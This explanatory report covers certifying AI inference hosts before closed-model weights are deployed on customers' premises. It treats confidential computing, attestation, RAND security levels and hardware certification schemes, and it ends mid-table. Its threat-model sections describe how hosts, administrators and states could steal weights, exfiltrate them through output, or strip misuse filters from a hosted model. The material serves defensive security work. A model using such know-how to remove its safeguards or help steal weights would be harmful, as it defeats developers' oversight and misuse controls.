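# Certifying AI hardware and inference hosts before they receive a controlled model

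## What is certified and why a model developer asks for it

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of closed models, such as Google with Gemini and Anthropic with Claude, therefore keep the weights on machines that they or a cloud partner control, and sell access over the network. Some customers want the model on their own server. This server is an inference host, a machine that runs a trained model for users. The host includes processors, accelerators (the chips, mostly GPUs, that do most of the arithmetic), firmware and software. The developer wants reason to trust the host before sending it the weights, and certification is one source of that trust.

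A bank is a typical customer. Local rules require Turkish banks to keep their systems and data inside the country, as an executive at Akbank explained in Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026). Other customers mainly want to pay less. Dell, which sells servers and so has an interest in the story, told reporters that one of its developers had run up a $3,400 cloud bill in one day, according to Computer Weekly's *As AI costs spiral, Dell pitches return to on-premise datacentres*.

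If the bank runs the model on its own servers, the developer risks having the weights stolen. A model has to be in memory to run, and on an ordinary server it is unencrypted there, so a system administrator can read it. A bank employee, or an intruder with an administrator's password, could copy the weights, and the developer could not get them back. A contract can forbid the copying. But according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the developer has no technical way to enforce the contract once the weights have left its data centre.

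### Three ways to deploy a model

In the introduction to its reference architecture, a published design for running proprietary models on customers' premises, the chip maker NVIDIA compares three ways to deploy a model. Serving the model through an API, where the customer's programs send requests over the network and receive answers, protects the developer's intellectual property. Running an open-weight model on the customer's own machines protects the customer's data, but the developer has given the weights away. The third option is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps code and data encrypted or isolated even while the chips are working on them. The developer delivers the weights encrypted, and the host can decrypt them only inside that protected area. NVIDIA says this protects both the developer's intellectual property and the customer's data.

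NVIDIA sells the hardware for the option that wins its comparison, and "both" is true only to the extent that the hardware is secure. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that the protection does not cover flaws in the application itself or network and storage security, and does not stop the operator from switching the workload off. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of the performance of an unprotected deployment, which suggests a small slowdown, though the figure is the vendor's own.

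### Closed models on customers' premises in 2026

Companies that had to keep their data on site often had to build their own models or use open ones. In 2026 several developers of closed models offered them an alternative. The promises about the weights differ a good deal between offers.

Gemini comes with the most explicit claim of hardware protection for the weights. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced that Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell's PowerEdge XE9780 servers, secured by NVIDIA's confidential computing. The model is offered through Google Distributed Cloud, Google's package of hardware and software for customers' own sites. Dell's announcement, as carried by IT-Online, gives the model as Gemini 3 Flash and mentions a secure BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) and security attestation. In its own post on the product, Dell states that both the models and the data remain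 encrypted from system memory to GPU memory, but this claim rests on the word of a company that sells the servers. The hosting company Cirrascale also began offering Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud in its data centres. The press release in StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026) promotes the offer as a way to keep sensitive data behind the customer's firewall, a promise that does not cover the weights.

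In May, NVIDIA wrote that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, planned to bring its latest models to Dell's on-premises systems, with confidential computing protecting model weights and enterprise data "end to end". NVIDIA has since listed Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies that use confidential computing to protect proprietary weights. DataCentreNews UK reported that customers will be able to choose fully on-premises or hybrid deployment.

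Claude followed at the start of December, through AWS AI Factories, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) installs in a customer's building. According to *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026), the customer supplies floor space, power and cooling, and AWS builds and runs everything else. Amazon advertises "zero operator access" to the chips under Nitro v7, the latest version of the hardware that isolates workloads on its servers. The isolation Infobae describes covers the customer's prompts, answers and uploaded files. The only evidence about the weights is indirect. UA.News' *AWS to enable Claude in customer data centers*, which relays TechCrunch, reports that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to put Claude in customers' data centres. Concern for the weights would explain that, but this is an inference.

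The Canadian developer Cohere plans to build NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal into its Model Vault service, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Confidential Bare Metal, which NVIDIA launched in October, lets a developer run its model on a dedicated server owned by a cloud provider or an enterprise, while the hardware protects both the model and the data.

Some offers described as "on-premises" do not move any model weights. According to NVIDIA's announcement, OpenAI's coding agent Codex will connect to Dell's data platform, and the two companies will explore further connections. ServeTheHome described the arrangement more broadly, counting OpenAI among the developers bringing frontier models to Dell customers' sites. With Anthropic's self-hosted agents, in private beta since November, the customer runs the servers, databases and tools around the model, but requests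 to the model still go to Anthropic or another provider, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Private Beta for Company-Run Claude Agent Infrastructure* (2026) explains. Neither developer needs to certify the customer's machine to hold model weights.

### Theft and the loss of safeguards

Vendors write mostly about theft. NVIDIA argues that the biggest risk for model providers is that the owner of the infrastructure steals the weights. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has built a specification to address the same risk, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which lets a developer set the conditions under which a host may decrypt a model. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Help Net Security that "WCM protects the model from the customer," whereas earlier products protected the customer from the model.

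Developers also want their safeguards to stay in place when a customer hosts the model. This motive gets less attention, but it may matter as much for the safety of powerful models. A developer that serves its model through an API can enforce safeguards from its own servers, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, and account closures. A customer that runs the model on a machine it administers can remove the filters without stealing anything. Hardware checks can help prevent this, because the developer can release the decryption key only if the host has loaded the exact software required, including the filters. This works only if the safeguards are part of the software being checked.

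Anthropic has already moved one safeguard onto infrastructure that its customers control. Business users of its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, must keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. Since November 2026, an early version of a new system has let them do so in their own cloud, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software runs 15-minute scans of the stored data there for signs of attacks. If it finds something, the customer receives the details and decides how to respond, while Anthropic receives an alert without the data. 24.kg's *Собственное облако клиента. Новую систему защиты данных представила Anthropic* reports this, citing Bloomberg. The arrangement covers stored conversations, not the weights, but Anthropic still needs a way to know that the scanner is running and that nobody has altered it, which is the kind of assurance a host certificate has to provide.

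In NVIDIA's proposed architecture, the developer does not see inputs or outputs, and the customer controls what the system may log. A bank would want the architecture mainly for this privacy, but the developer can no longer monitor the model from outside, so any safeguard it still wants has to run inside the host.

### The parties and the basic concepts

The model developer owns the weights and decides who may run them. The host operator owns or administers the inference host. The data owner is the customer who supplies the prompts and files. NVIDIA describes a circle of distrust among them, in which the developer fears that the operator will copy the model, the operator fears that the developer's software contains malicious code, and the data owner fears that either will look at its data.

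One organisation can fill several of these roles, which changes the developer's risks. A bank that runs Gemini on its own Dell servers is both operator and data owner. With Claude in an AI Factory, the bank houses the machine but AWS operates it. AWS already hosted Claude in its own data centres, so the main change for Anthropic is the machine's location. With Confidential Bare Metal, the developer operates the server itself, and NVIDIA treats the company that owns the infrastructure as untrusted.

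The protected area inside the host is a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware isolates it from the rest of the machine and encrypts its memory so that neither the operating system nor the administrator can read it. Older TEEs covered only the main processor, which is not enough for AI because the main processor sends the work to accelerators. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes security specifications, argues that the protection has to cover the whole path from the main processor to the accelerators.

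A TEE running the wrong software protects nothing, so the developer also needs to know what the host has loaded. The host shows this with measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of its firmware and software. Each hash is a short string that changes if even one byte of the original does. The device signs its measurements with its own key, which the manufacturer has certified, and the signed bundle is called the attestation. A service called the verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of approved components. If the result satisfies the developer's policy, another service, the key broker, releases the key that decrypts the weights. Otherwise the file on the bank's disk stays unreadable. The key's release has to depend on the check because, as Trusted Computing Group points out, a verifier that only logs attestations that nobody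 reads has no effect on security.

### Certification, attestation and admission

People use "certified host" loosely to refer to certification, attestation or admission. In certification, an identified body states that a type of product or a site meets a published requirement. If the product is a given server model with a given firmware version, for example, the statement covers every unit of that type. Attestation concerns the state of one machine at one moment. Admission is the developer's decision to let that machine receive the model.

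A host can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A server of a certified type may be running firmware from before the last security fix. A machine that passes attestation may belong to a customer the developer does not want to serve, or be in a country where the developer is not allowed to provide the model. According to Trusted Computing Group, a cloud operator's policy includes questions such as whether the device is in the expected data centre and whether the operator could track it through the supply chain. Someone has to answer these questions from records or inspection, because firmware measurements don't cover them.

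Attestation also depends on certification for much of its meaning, because a measurement identifies software without showing whether the software is any good. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a state that forces a cloud provider to install a compromised build. If the provider had published the reference value itself, the build's hash would still match. On this account, a hash becomes meaningful once it is tied to something real, such as an audit. A developer that accepts a reference value is therefore also accepting somebody's judgement of the code, so it should know who made that judgement.

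### Who stands behind the word "certified"

The weakest basis is the supplier's own declaration, with or without a test. OPAQUE publishes a suite of 91 checks that anyone can run against an implementation of its specification. Passing is useful to a programmer, but the suite uses synthetic evidence and does not cryptographically verify the GPU. Help Net Security notes that confirming the hardware therefore requires a separate test on the actual machine.

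Validation by a vendor goes further, since another company has tried the combination, and vendors commonly call this certification too. Sina reported that Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo supply servers for NVIDIA's confidential computing through the NVIDIA-Certified Systems programme. Data Centre Magazine (2026) described an HPE server as undergoing certification for Fortanix Confidential AI, a product of a security company that works with NVIDIA. ServeTheHome calls Dell's AI Ecosystem Program a validation framework. Buyers can use such programmes to learn which products the vendors expect to work together. However, the vendors profit when they find products compatible, and a server's compatibility with a security product does not show that it can withstand an attacker.

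Independent certification needs a body with no stake in the sale, which tests against a published requirement and issues the result under its own name. If the scheme is accredited, another authority has checked that the body is competent to do this. The Trusted Computing Group argues for a related approach for software, in which all cloud customers could rely on one vetted audit per vendor, because nobody can audit every piece of code separately.

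It is unclear whether an accredited scheme exists for inference hosts, meaning the whole machine with its software and not just its chips or the building around it. Neither Trusted Computing Group's article nor Help Net Security's account of the OPAQUE specification mentions one. NVIDIA tells customers that its technology "does not certify a workload by itself" and refers them to their own security and compliance teams. This is weak evidence that no scheme exists, since these sources could easily omit a new or national one. But a developer that cannot point to an accredited scheme has to write the requirement itself and then decide whose tests it will accept.

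## Deciding which attackers the host must resist

The issuer of a certificate has to specify which asset the host protects, from which attacker and for how long. A certificate that only calls the host "secure" gives the developer little to rely on, because a server that protects its weights from a remote hacker can still lose them to a technician with physical access, the right equipment and a couple of days.

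*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, includes the threat model of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The threat model covers attacks on the code and data inside a trusted execution environment, while the program runs, by anyone who owns, operates or has broken into the platform. The aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth.

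That period may be too short for a model developer. A thief who copies the encrypted weights from a bank's disk can keep the file for years and wait for the key to leak or someone to break the encryption. The weights therefore need protection for as long as they are worth stealing, which may continue well after the licence ends.

### The attackers, from weakest to strongest

A remote intruder breaks in over the network, through a software flaw or a stolen password. Even if the intruder gains administrator rights, a TEE should expose only encrypted memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists software attacks, including attempts to roll the software back to an older version, among the threats that NVIDIA's chips address.

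Another tenant is a second customer on the same physical machine, which is common in a cloud. NVIDIA assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine and disables the performance counters that another tenant could use to infer what the chip is doing. Some risk remains. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of flaws that let a program escape its virtual machine or learn secrets from the processor's cache. A bank that has the server to itself can mostly ignore this attacker.

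The host's administrator already has the access that an intruder would have to steal. Administrators control the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. They can also log in to a small management computer on the motherboard, which normally gives access to everything in the server. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's GPUs block every path from this computer to customer data and disable their own debugging ports.

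An attacker with physical access can attach equipment to the machine, such as a device inserted into the memory or PCIe connection to record traffic. NVIDIA says it protects against "basic" physical attacks like this one but excludes "sophisticated" ones. Protection also depends on the chip generation. Eight-GPU Hopper systems send data between GPUs unencrypted, while Blackwell systems encrypt it. A certificate for "NVIDIA confidential computing" would not show whether this traffic is encrypted unless it named the generation.

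A state can combine all these methods and add bribery or force. For the strongest case, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. NVIDIA does not claim that its TEE would withstand such an operation.

The hardware supplier is the hardest attacker to deal with, because the whole scheme depends on trusting it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that anyone who can alter a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all other protections. Attestation can expose a counterfeit chip or outdated firmware but not a dishonest vendor, because the device signs its evidence with a key that the vendor has certified. Nertney and Mandakolathur nevertheless present attestation as a way to confirm that hardware vendors "did the right thing".

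### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for these attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the attacks a system can probably defeat. Security level 1 (SL1) is enough against amateurs, and SL2 is enough against professional hackers who make a moderate effort. SL3 adds criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 such operations a year. SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions.

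The researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. They assigned each defence to the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it stops. The experts agreed much more about what weak attackers could do than about what states could do, so an SL5 claim rests on less certain estimates than an SL2 claim.

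A developer cannot simply require SL3 of a customer's host. RAND considered on-premises deployment, but it wrote its measures for AI companies to apply to themselves. At SL3 these include posting guards, searching for unauthorised devices and requiring several people to approve sensitive operations. If the customer is a bank, the bank would have to do all this, even though it is one of the parties the developer is guarding against. RAND also introduces confidential computing, which runs the model in a TEE, only at SL4, but a developer that does not trust the host's administrator needs it even for a model of modest value.

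RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state stealing in secret, but warns that companies will find protection significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A host in a state data centre is an extreme case because the state already controls the building.

RAND also says its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Later work has kept the five levels and concentrated on the top one. Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of an SL5 standard in March 2026 for a task force that includes security staff from AI developers. They want SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. Their design disconnects the whole network from the outside world and keeps the weights in isolated enclaves, each within a single building. The draft is mainly for a developer close to automating its own research, so it offers little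 to one that wants to put a model in a customer's machine room.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is closer to the subject because it covers facilities that only run trained models. Its design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. RAND says such centres can be built today with proven technologies. Their drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

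Others doubt that companies can reach SL5 alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments have the necessary powers, and that private firms lack the incentive because most of the benefit goes to society. These views are compatible, because a design can be technically feasible even if no company would pay for it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* suggests starting with a standard based on current best practice and raising it in phases until it covers advanced state attackers. Governments could then refer to it in procurement and export rules.

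RAND has also applied the method to the research ideas behind a model. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal them and notes that a brief conversation can be enough to convey some. A host certificate offers little protection against leaks of this kind.

### Separate requirements for user data and for weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the confidentiality of user data and of the model as independent goals. A system can achieve either without the other, so a certificate for "confidential inference" should state which it covers.

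User data needs protection like that of an encrypted conversation between the customer and the model. Nobody else, including the host and its other programs, may read or change the prompts and answers. A system fails this requirement if the service provider decrypts a prompt before passing it to the TEE. The customer may also want to verify that the program is the real inference service and that it does not save, copy or log the data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make this check optional, but a customer that skips it must trust the model's owner as well as the service provider.

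Only the inference service may have access to the weights, and the developer must confirm that the service is the one it authorised. The developer must also be able to trace where the weights go inside the program, to make sure that nothing copies them out. The requirement also covers attempts to reconstruct the weights or the architecture by studying the deployed model, which encrypted memory does nothing to prevent.

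Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the assurance broken if the operator hosts the key service and only software rules protect it, because the operator could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. The bank in the earlier example should therefore not run the key service for the model it hosts.

For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic take three further conditions from RAND's 2024 report:

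- The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is generated and stored inside the TEE.
- The code in the TEE is specified in advance, audited and signed.

The condition on the key rules out the simple design where an outside broker holds the key and sends it to an approved host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key service has to run inside the TEE, which they say is hard to engineer with some current products. At these levels, the developer may even want to hide the weights from its own staff, starting with initial training.

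### What attestation leaves uncovered

Attestation can show that the approved program is running, but that program may have a bug. The program that serves the model has to read input from strangers, and an error in handling that input could let an attacker run code inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list the Linux kernel and PyTorch, a common library for running models, among the components whose flaws endanger the enclave. They therefore recommend minimizing outside code and auditing what remains.

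Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude denial of service, so availability isn't guaranteed either. This is mostly harmless for the developer, since a model that is switched off leaks nothing. A hospital or emergency service that depends on the model would need a separate guarantee of availability.

The hardest gap to close is the model's ordinary output, because the host has to release it. A customer can collect the answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them, which is called distillation. A TEE doesn't prevent this even when it works as intended. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attacks, and its SL3 measures include a limit on how many queries one set of credentials can make. The limit slows copying, but a large customer has legitimate reasons to make many queries.

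Output can also carry the weights if an attacker has taken over the program inside the TEE. Thiergart and colleagues address this with a hardware limit on how much data can leave the enclave per second. This works only if the weights are much larger than the output users need. A server that produces 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each, outputs 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 290 days to leave, even if every byte carried stolen data. This would be a strong defence for a six-month licence, but over three years almost four terabytes could leave.

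On a customer's premises, the limiter would also have to be inside the protected hardware. A limiter on the bank's network would not stop the bank, because the bank receives the output before it reaches the limiter.

### An owner alone with the machine

Confidential computing is meant for cases where the developer does not trust the server's owner. It may not work against an owner who has private physical access to the server for a year, and the assessments from 2025 and 2026 give little reason for confidence that it does.

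Thiergart and colleagues write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. That is slightly too strong for NVIDIA, whose threat model covers basic physical attacks, but their main point is right. A chip has to hold data unencrypted while it computes, so the compute cores and the accelerator's memory need their own protection against tampering. They add that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on the main processor's TEE. An owner who defeats that TEE may therefore be able to defeat the GPU's protection too.

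*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) draws on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, and similarly lists robust protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers as an open challenge. Researchers have also published physical attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs).

Some guidance claims more protection than the hardware vendors do. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". NVIDIA's list of exclusions contradicts this for its GPUs. A developer should rely on the scope of protection the vendor states.

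The designers did consider untrusted owners, since the Confidential Computing Consortium names the owner as an attacker. But the exclusions suggest that commercial TEEs are built to resist an owner who attacks through software or with fairly simple equipment. They do not support a claim that these TEEs would resist an unsupervised owner with a laboratory.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, proposes that hardware enforcing AI rules should reveal tampering, much as nuclear inspections do, rather than have to withstand every attempt. This makes sense for a treaty, where the parties want to catch cheating. It helps less with protecting weights, because finding a broken seal does not undo the copying of a model. A developer could still use the evidence to claim damages or refuse to supply the customer with its next model.

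### Two security claims compared

Suppose that a developer has a mid-value commercial model, one that a competitor would like to have but that poses no special danger. It expects to replace the model in 18 months. It could write this claim:

> For 18 months after delivery, a host of type H with firmware F prevents anyone who attacks it over the network, shares the server or administers it from reading the weights. The claim also covers a person who records traffic on the memory or PCIe connection. It does not cover more advanced physical attacks, operations by states or a dishonest chip maker.

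The same developer has another model that can find and exploit software flaws well enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands. Its claim has to go much further:

> As long as the weights would be useful for serious attacks, no intelligence service, owner of the host, or person who can enter the building can read them or run the model without its misuse filters. This claim covers physical attacks and tampering with the hardware before delivery.

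The requirements below are illustrative, but they draw on the measures described above.

| Requirement | Mid-value commercial model | Model with dangerous cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacker | Administrator with simple equipment | State, possibly with the owner's help |
| Physical protection | Encrypted memory and connections | Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, plus a controlled site |
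| Decryption key | Held by a broker that the developer controls | Generated and kept inside the TEE |
| Software in the TEE | Measured and reviewed by the developer | Specified in advance, independently audited and signed, with the misuse filters included |
| Output | Query limits for each account | Query limits and a hardware cap on outgoing data |
| Chip supplier | Trusted | Assessed continuously, with components inspected before use |

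Vendors already offer something close to the first claim, and its weaknesses are tolerable because the loss from a stolen model is mainly commercial. Most competitors will license the model if stealing it costs more.

That reasoning fails for the second model. RAND warns against judging security by what an attack would cost to develop, because states build their tools once and use them many times. An attacker also needs to compromise only one host, since every host holds the same weights. Given the gaps in current commercial hardware, a developer could not honestly make the second claim for a server in a customer's own machine room. It could instead offer access to the model in a purpose-built facility or license the customer a less dangerous model.

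## Certifying the chip, firmware and server

A security claim about "a host of type H with firmware F" is useful only if the developer knows exactly what H and F are and who has examined them. None of the schemes below covers a whole inference host, so the developer has to combine evidence from several sources, and much of it comes from companies that sell the hardware.

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a form for recording the details of such a machine. NVIDIA has filled it in for a Dell PowerEdge XE7745, a server with two AMD EPYC 9555 processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. That server is the example host from here on.

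### The layers that need evidence

The lowest layer is the chip. Inside a processor or GPU, a small circuit called the root of trust holds the device's signing key and runs the first code after power-on. That code is part of the silicon, so the manufacturer can't patch a mistake in chips it has already sold. An attacker who uses such a mistake to take control of the root of trust can sign false measurements that the verifier will accept.

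The root of trust checks the firmware's signature before loading it. The example host's firmware includes the BIOS, the GPU firmware (VBIOS), and the firmware for the processors' security hardware and for iDRAC, Dell's management computer on the motherboard. The server layer is how Dell has assembled and configured the parts, including which slots hold the GPUs and which BIOS settings turn on the processor's TEE.

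The next layer up is the host software, the operating system and hypervisor that the bank's administrators control. Even with a TEE, this software performs some security functions. Under NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements*, for example, the host has to put the GPU into confidential-computing mode before the protected virtual machine starts. The last layer is the guest image, the disk image of that virtual machine, which contains the program that works with the decrypted weights.

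### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The vendor writes a security target, a document that lists what the product protects and against which threats. A licensed laboratory tests the product against this document, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The process usually takes many months. The certificate covers only the version and configuration the laboratory tested. If the product changes, the certification body decides whether the vendor needs a new evaluation.

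A certificate's coverage depends largely on the security target, which lists the threats the product is evaluated against. Some types of product have a standard list of threats. Where there isn't one, a chip maker can leave physical attacks by the owner out of the target and still earn a valid certificate.

The certificate also records how strong an attacker the laboratory imitated when it looked for weaknesses. According to sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*, an entry in a public database of certificates, NVIDIA holds a certificate with grade AVA_VAN.3 for its automotive virtualisation software. At grade 3, on a scale that runs to 5, the laboratory imitates an attacker of "enhanced-basic" ability. That might be enough against a bank's administrator with simple tools, but not against an intelligence service. The certificate also covers only software for cars,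 so it doesn't support a claim about a data-centre GPU.

### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, sign messages and store keys. An accredited laboratory tests the module. A joint US and Canadian programme, headed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

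A FIPS-validated module can be much smaller than the product that contains it. Thales TCT, which sells such modules, gives the example of a server whose validated module is a cryptographic card inside it. A salesperson could call that server "FIPS-validated" even though the validation doesn't cover its GPUs. The tests also leave out much of what a TEE does. A GPU can encrypt its traffic correctly and still have a flaw that lets the hypervisor read its memory by another route.

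At level 2 of the standard's four security levels, a module has to show evidence of tampering, for example on a seal or coating, but it doesn't have to prevent it. That evidence may not deter an owner from opening a GPU to steal a model.

Validation is slow. A module on Amazon's Nitro card spent at least 377 days in NIST's queue, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It waited 329 days for the review to begin, and the review took 25 days. The next step can be up to the programme, the laboratory or the vendor, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, so the government isn't always responsible for the delay.

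A certificate usually lasts five years, according to the testing laboratory atsec, while a faster interim certificate lasts two and gives less assurance. The expiry date is public. NIST's *Certificate #4955*, for example, runs until 27 January 2030. The validation covers only the tested firmware versions, so a GPU may stop matching its certificate long before it expires if the operator installs an update, even a security fix that makes the GPU safer.

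### The Open Compute Project's firmware reviews

The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, started its S.A.F.E. programme in 2023 to have outside firms review firmware. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process for NCC Group, which sells these reviews. The device vendor hires an approved firm and gives it internal documents, circuit diagrams and access to engineers. The reviewers start with a threat model, then work through up to three scopes, each building on the one before.

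Scope 1 covers flaws that would let an attacker compromise a single component, and reviewers find many of these by reading source code. Scope 2 covers how components interact. In one device, reviewers found unclear trust boundaries between the main system and a new TEE, so one could exploit the other.

Scope 3 covers physical attacks, which makes it the most relevant for a developer that doesn't trust the host's owner. IOActive (2026), another review firm, lists the root of trust and long-term secrets among the parts that may need Scope 3 testing. Testers look for secrets that leak through signals such as power consumption. They also try fault injection, which disturbs a chip at a precise moment so that it skips a check. Kondziela and colleagues report that NCC Group used fault injection against one device's secure boot, the process that rejects unsigned firmware, and quickly showed that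 such attacks were plausible.

A S.A.F.E. review does not give a pass or fail result. The vendor receives a confidential report, fixes the problems and can ask for a retest. It then decides whether to publish a short signed report, which it must do to claim endorsement. A vendor can therefore withhold embarrassing results, and a published report may still list open issues.

Other descriptions make the programme sound more like certification. Microsoft writes that the reviewer attests to "the quality of the component". According to Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, the device becomes an "approved product" with a logo once the reviewer submits the report. A developer should read the short report, because the logo doesn't show the review's scope or the open issues. This may improve, as Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes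 companion requirements against which a reviewer can confirm compliance.

The reviews can be fairly quick. Under the S.A.F.E. programme, two NCC Group consultants spent 30 person-days testing Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their products (NCC Group, 2023). While retesting the fixes that October, NCC Group found another flaw, which the Caliptra team corrected within the week. Skilled reviewers can find a lot in that time, but a state can spend years on the same code and may find flaws they missed.

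The endorsement covers one product with one firmware version. For a new release, the vendor gives the reviewers a list of the differences, and the reviewers concentrate on those. This reduces the work of renewal, but a weakness that the first reviewers missed in the old code may go unnoticed for several releases.

### NVIDIA-Certified Systems

The example host's certificate mostly covers performance. NVIDIA lists the XE7745 with the RTX PRO 6000 as a certified system in configuration 2-8-5-200, meaning two processors, eight GPUs, five network adapters and an average network bandwidth of 200 gigabits per second.

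The programme runs more than 25 software tests on workloads such as training, inference and rendering. The tests catch overheating, poor BIOS settings and cards in the wrong slot. The configuration guide has the same emphasis, recommending, for example, at least twice as much system memory as GPU memory. The example host has 768 GB of GPU memory and about 1.5 TB of system memory, so it just about meets this.

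NVIDIA states that specific security recommendations are beyond the guide's scope. It names two security features that certification validates: TPM 2.0, a standard security chip that can support attestation, and compatibility with UEFI, the modern form of BIOS. An older description, NVIDIA (2023), adds tests of system-level security and hardware-based key management. As described, these tests check that features work and don't include attempts to steal data from the machine.

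NVIDIA also has a category for systems certified for confidential computing. It says the testing "validates robust application performance with Confidential Computing", which is useful to a bank concerned about speed but gives a developer no evidence that the protection holds. A buyer could easily mistake this certification for a security evaluation.

The listing gives no firmware version or test date, so it stays the same when the operator updates the firmware. It can also cover several variants of a GPU. For example, a server that NVIDIA validated with the A100 is certified for both the 40 GB and 80 GB versions. Compatibility certificates can be more exact. Arm (2025) certified an NVIDIA GH200 system mainly for its ability to run standard operating systems, and gave the exact versions of the system and management firmware.

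NVIDIA's endorsement of complete AI cluster designs goes a little further. Its Design Review Board requires certified servers and vets the parts list, and NVIDIA shows endorsed designs built on the XE7745. A vetted parts list helps a developer find out what is in the machine, but the board doesn't claim to test the designs' resistance to theft.

### Certificates held by AI accelerators in 2026

NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from the older Hopper generation, has the clearest security certificate for an AI accelerator. Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA obtain it, announced the FIPS 140-3 level 2 validation (certificate number 5446) in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*.

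sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists the H100 as under test from 22 February 2024. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates the preceding certificate, number 5445, to 28 July 2026, so NIST probably issued the H100's at about the same time, roughly 29 months after testing began. By then NVIDIA was already selling Blackwell, the generation in the example host.

It is unclear whether any Blackwell GPU has a FIPS certificate. NIST's *IUT List*, which covers modules under test at laboratories, showed 225 modules on 28 November 2026, and none was named as a GPU. But a module leaves that list when the laboratory submits its report, so a Blackwell GPU could already be further along. A module from Vera, NVIDIA's newer data-centre processor, had reached the next stage, review by NIST's programme, which began on 16 September 2026 according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

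Fortanix supplies the key-release system for the example host, and its DSM Appliance was added to the list of modules under test on 27 November. The listing is weak evidence of security. NIST describes the list as a marketing service for vendors, and the programme has no detailed information about a module at that stage. To get a module listed, a vendor only has to have a contract with an accredited laboratory and have the module and its documents on the laboratory's premises.

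Lightwave's *Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. program addresses data center security issues* names AMD, SK Hynix and Intel as early participants in the program. A company's participation doesn't cover all its products, so a developer has to look for a report on the exact accelerator and firmware. The evidence described here for the example host consists of a performance certificate for the server, with no confirmed independent security certificate for its GPUs.

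### The validated configuration, field by field

A validated configuration is an exact combination of server, chips, firmware and software that someone has tested together. NVIDIA's form divides the configuration into nine fields and names the parties that must supply evidence for each. In the example host, the processor's TEE is AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines created by QEMU.

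| Field | Example host | Marked "confirm" | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server platform | Dell PowerEdge XE7745 with eight GPUs on PCIe cards | BIOS version and iDRAC firmware | Server maker or integrator |
| Processor TEE | Two EPYC 9555; SEV-SNP on, with firmware 1.55 or later | Microcode version and names of BIOS settings | Server maker or integrator, with the platform's security owner |
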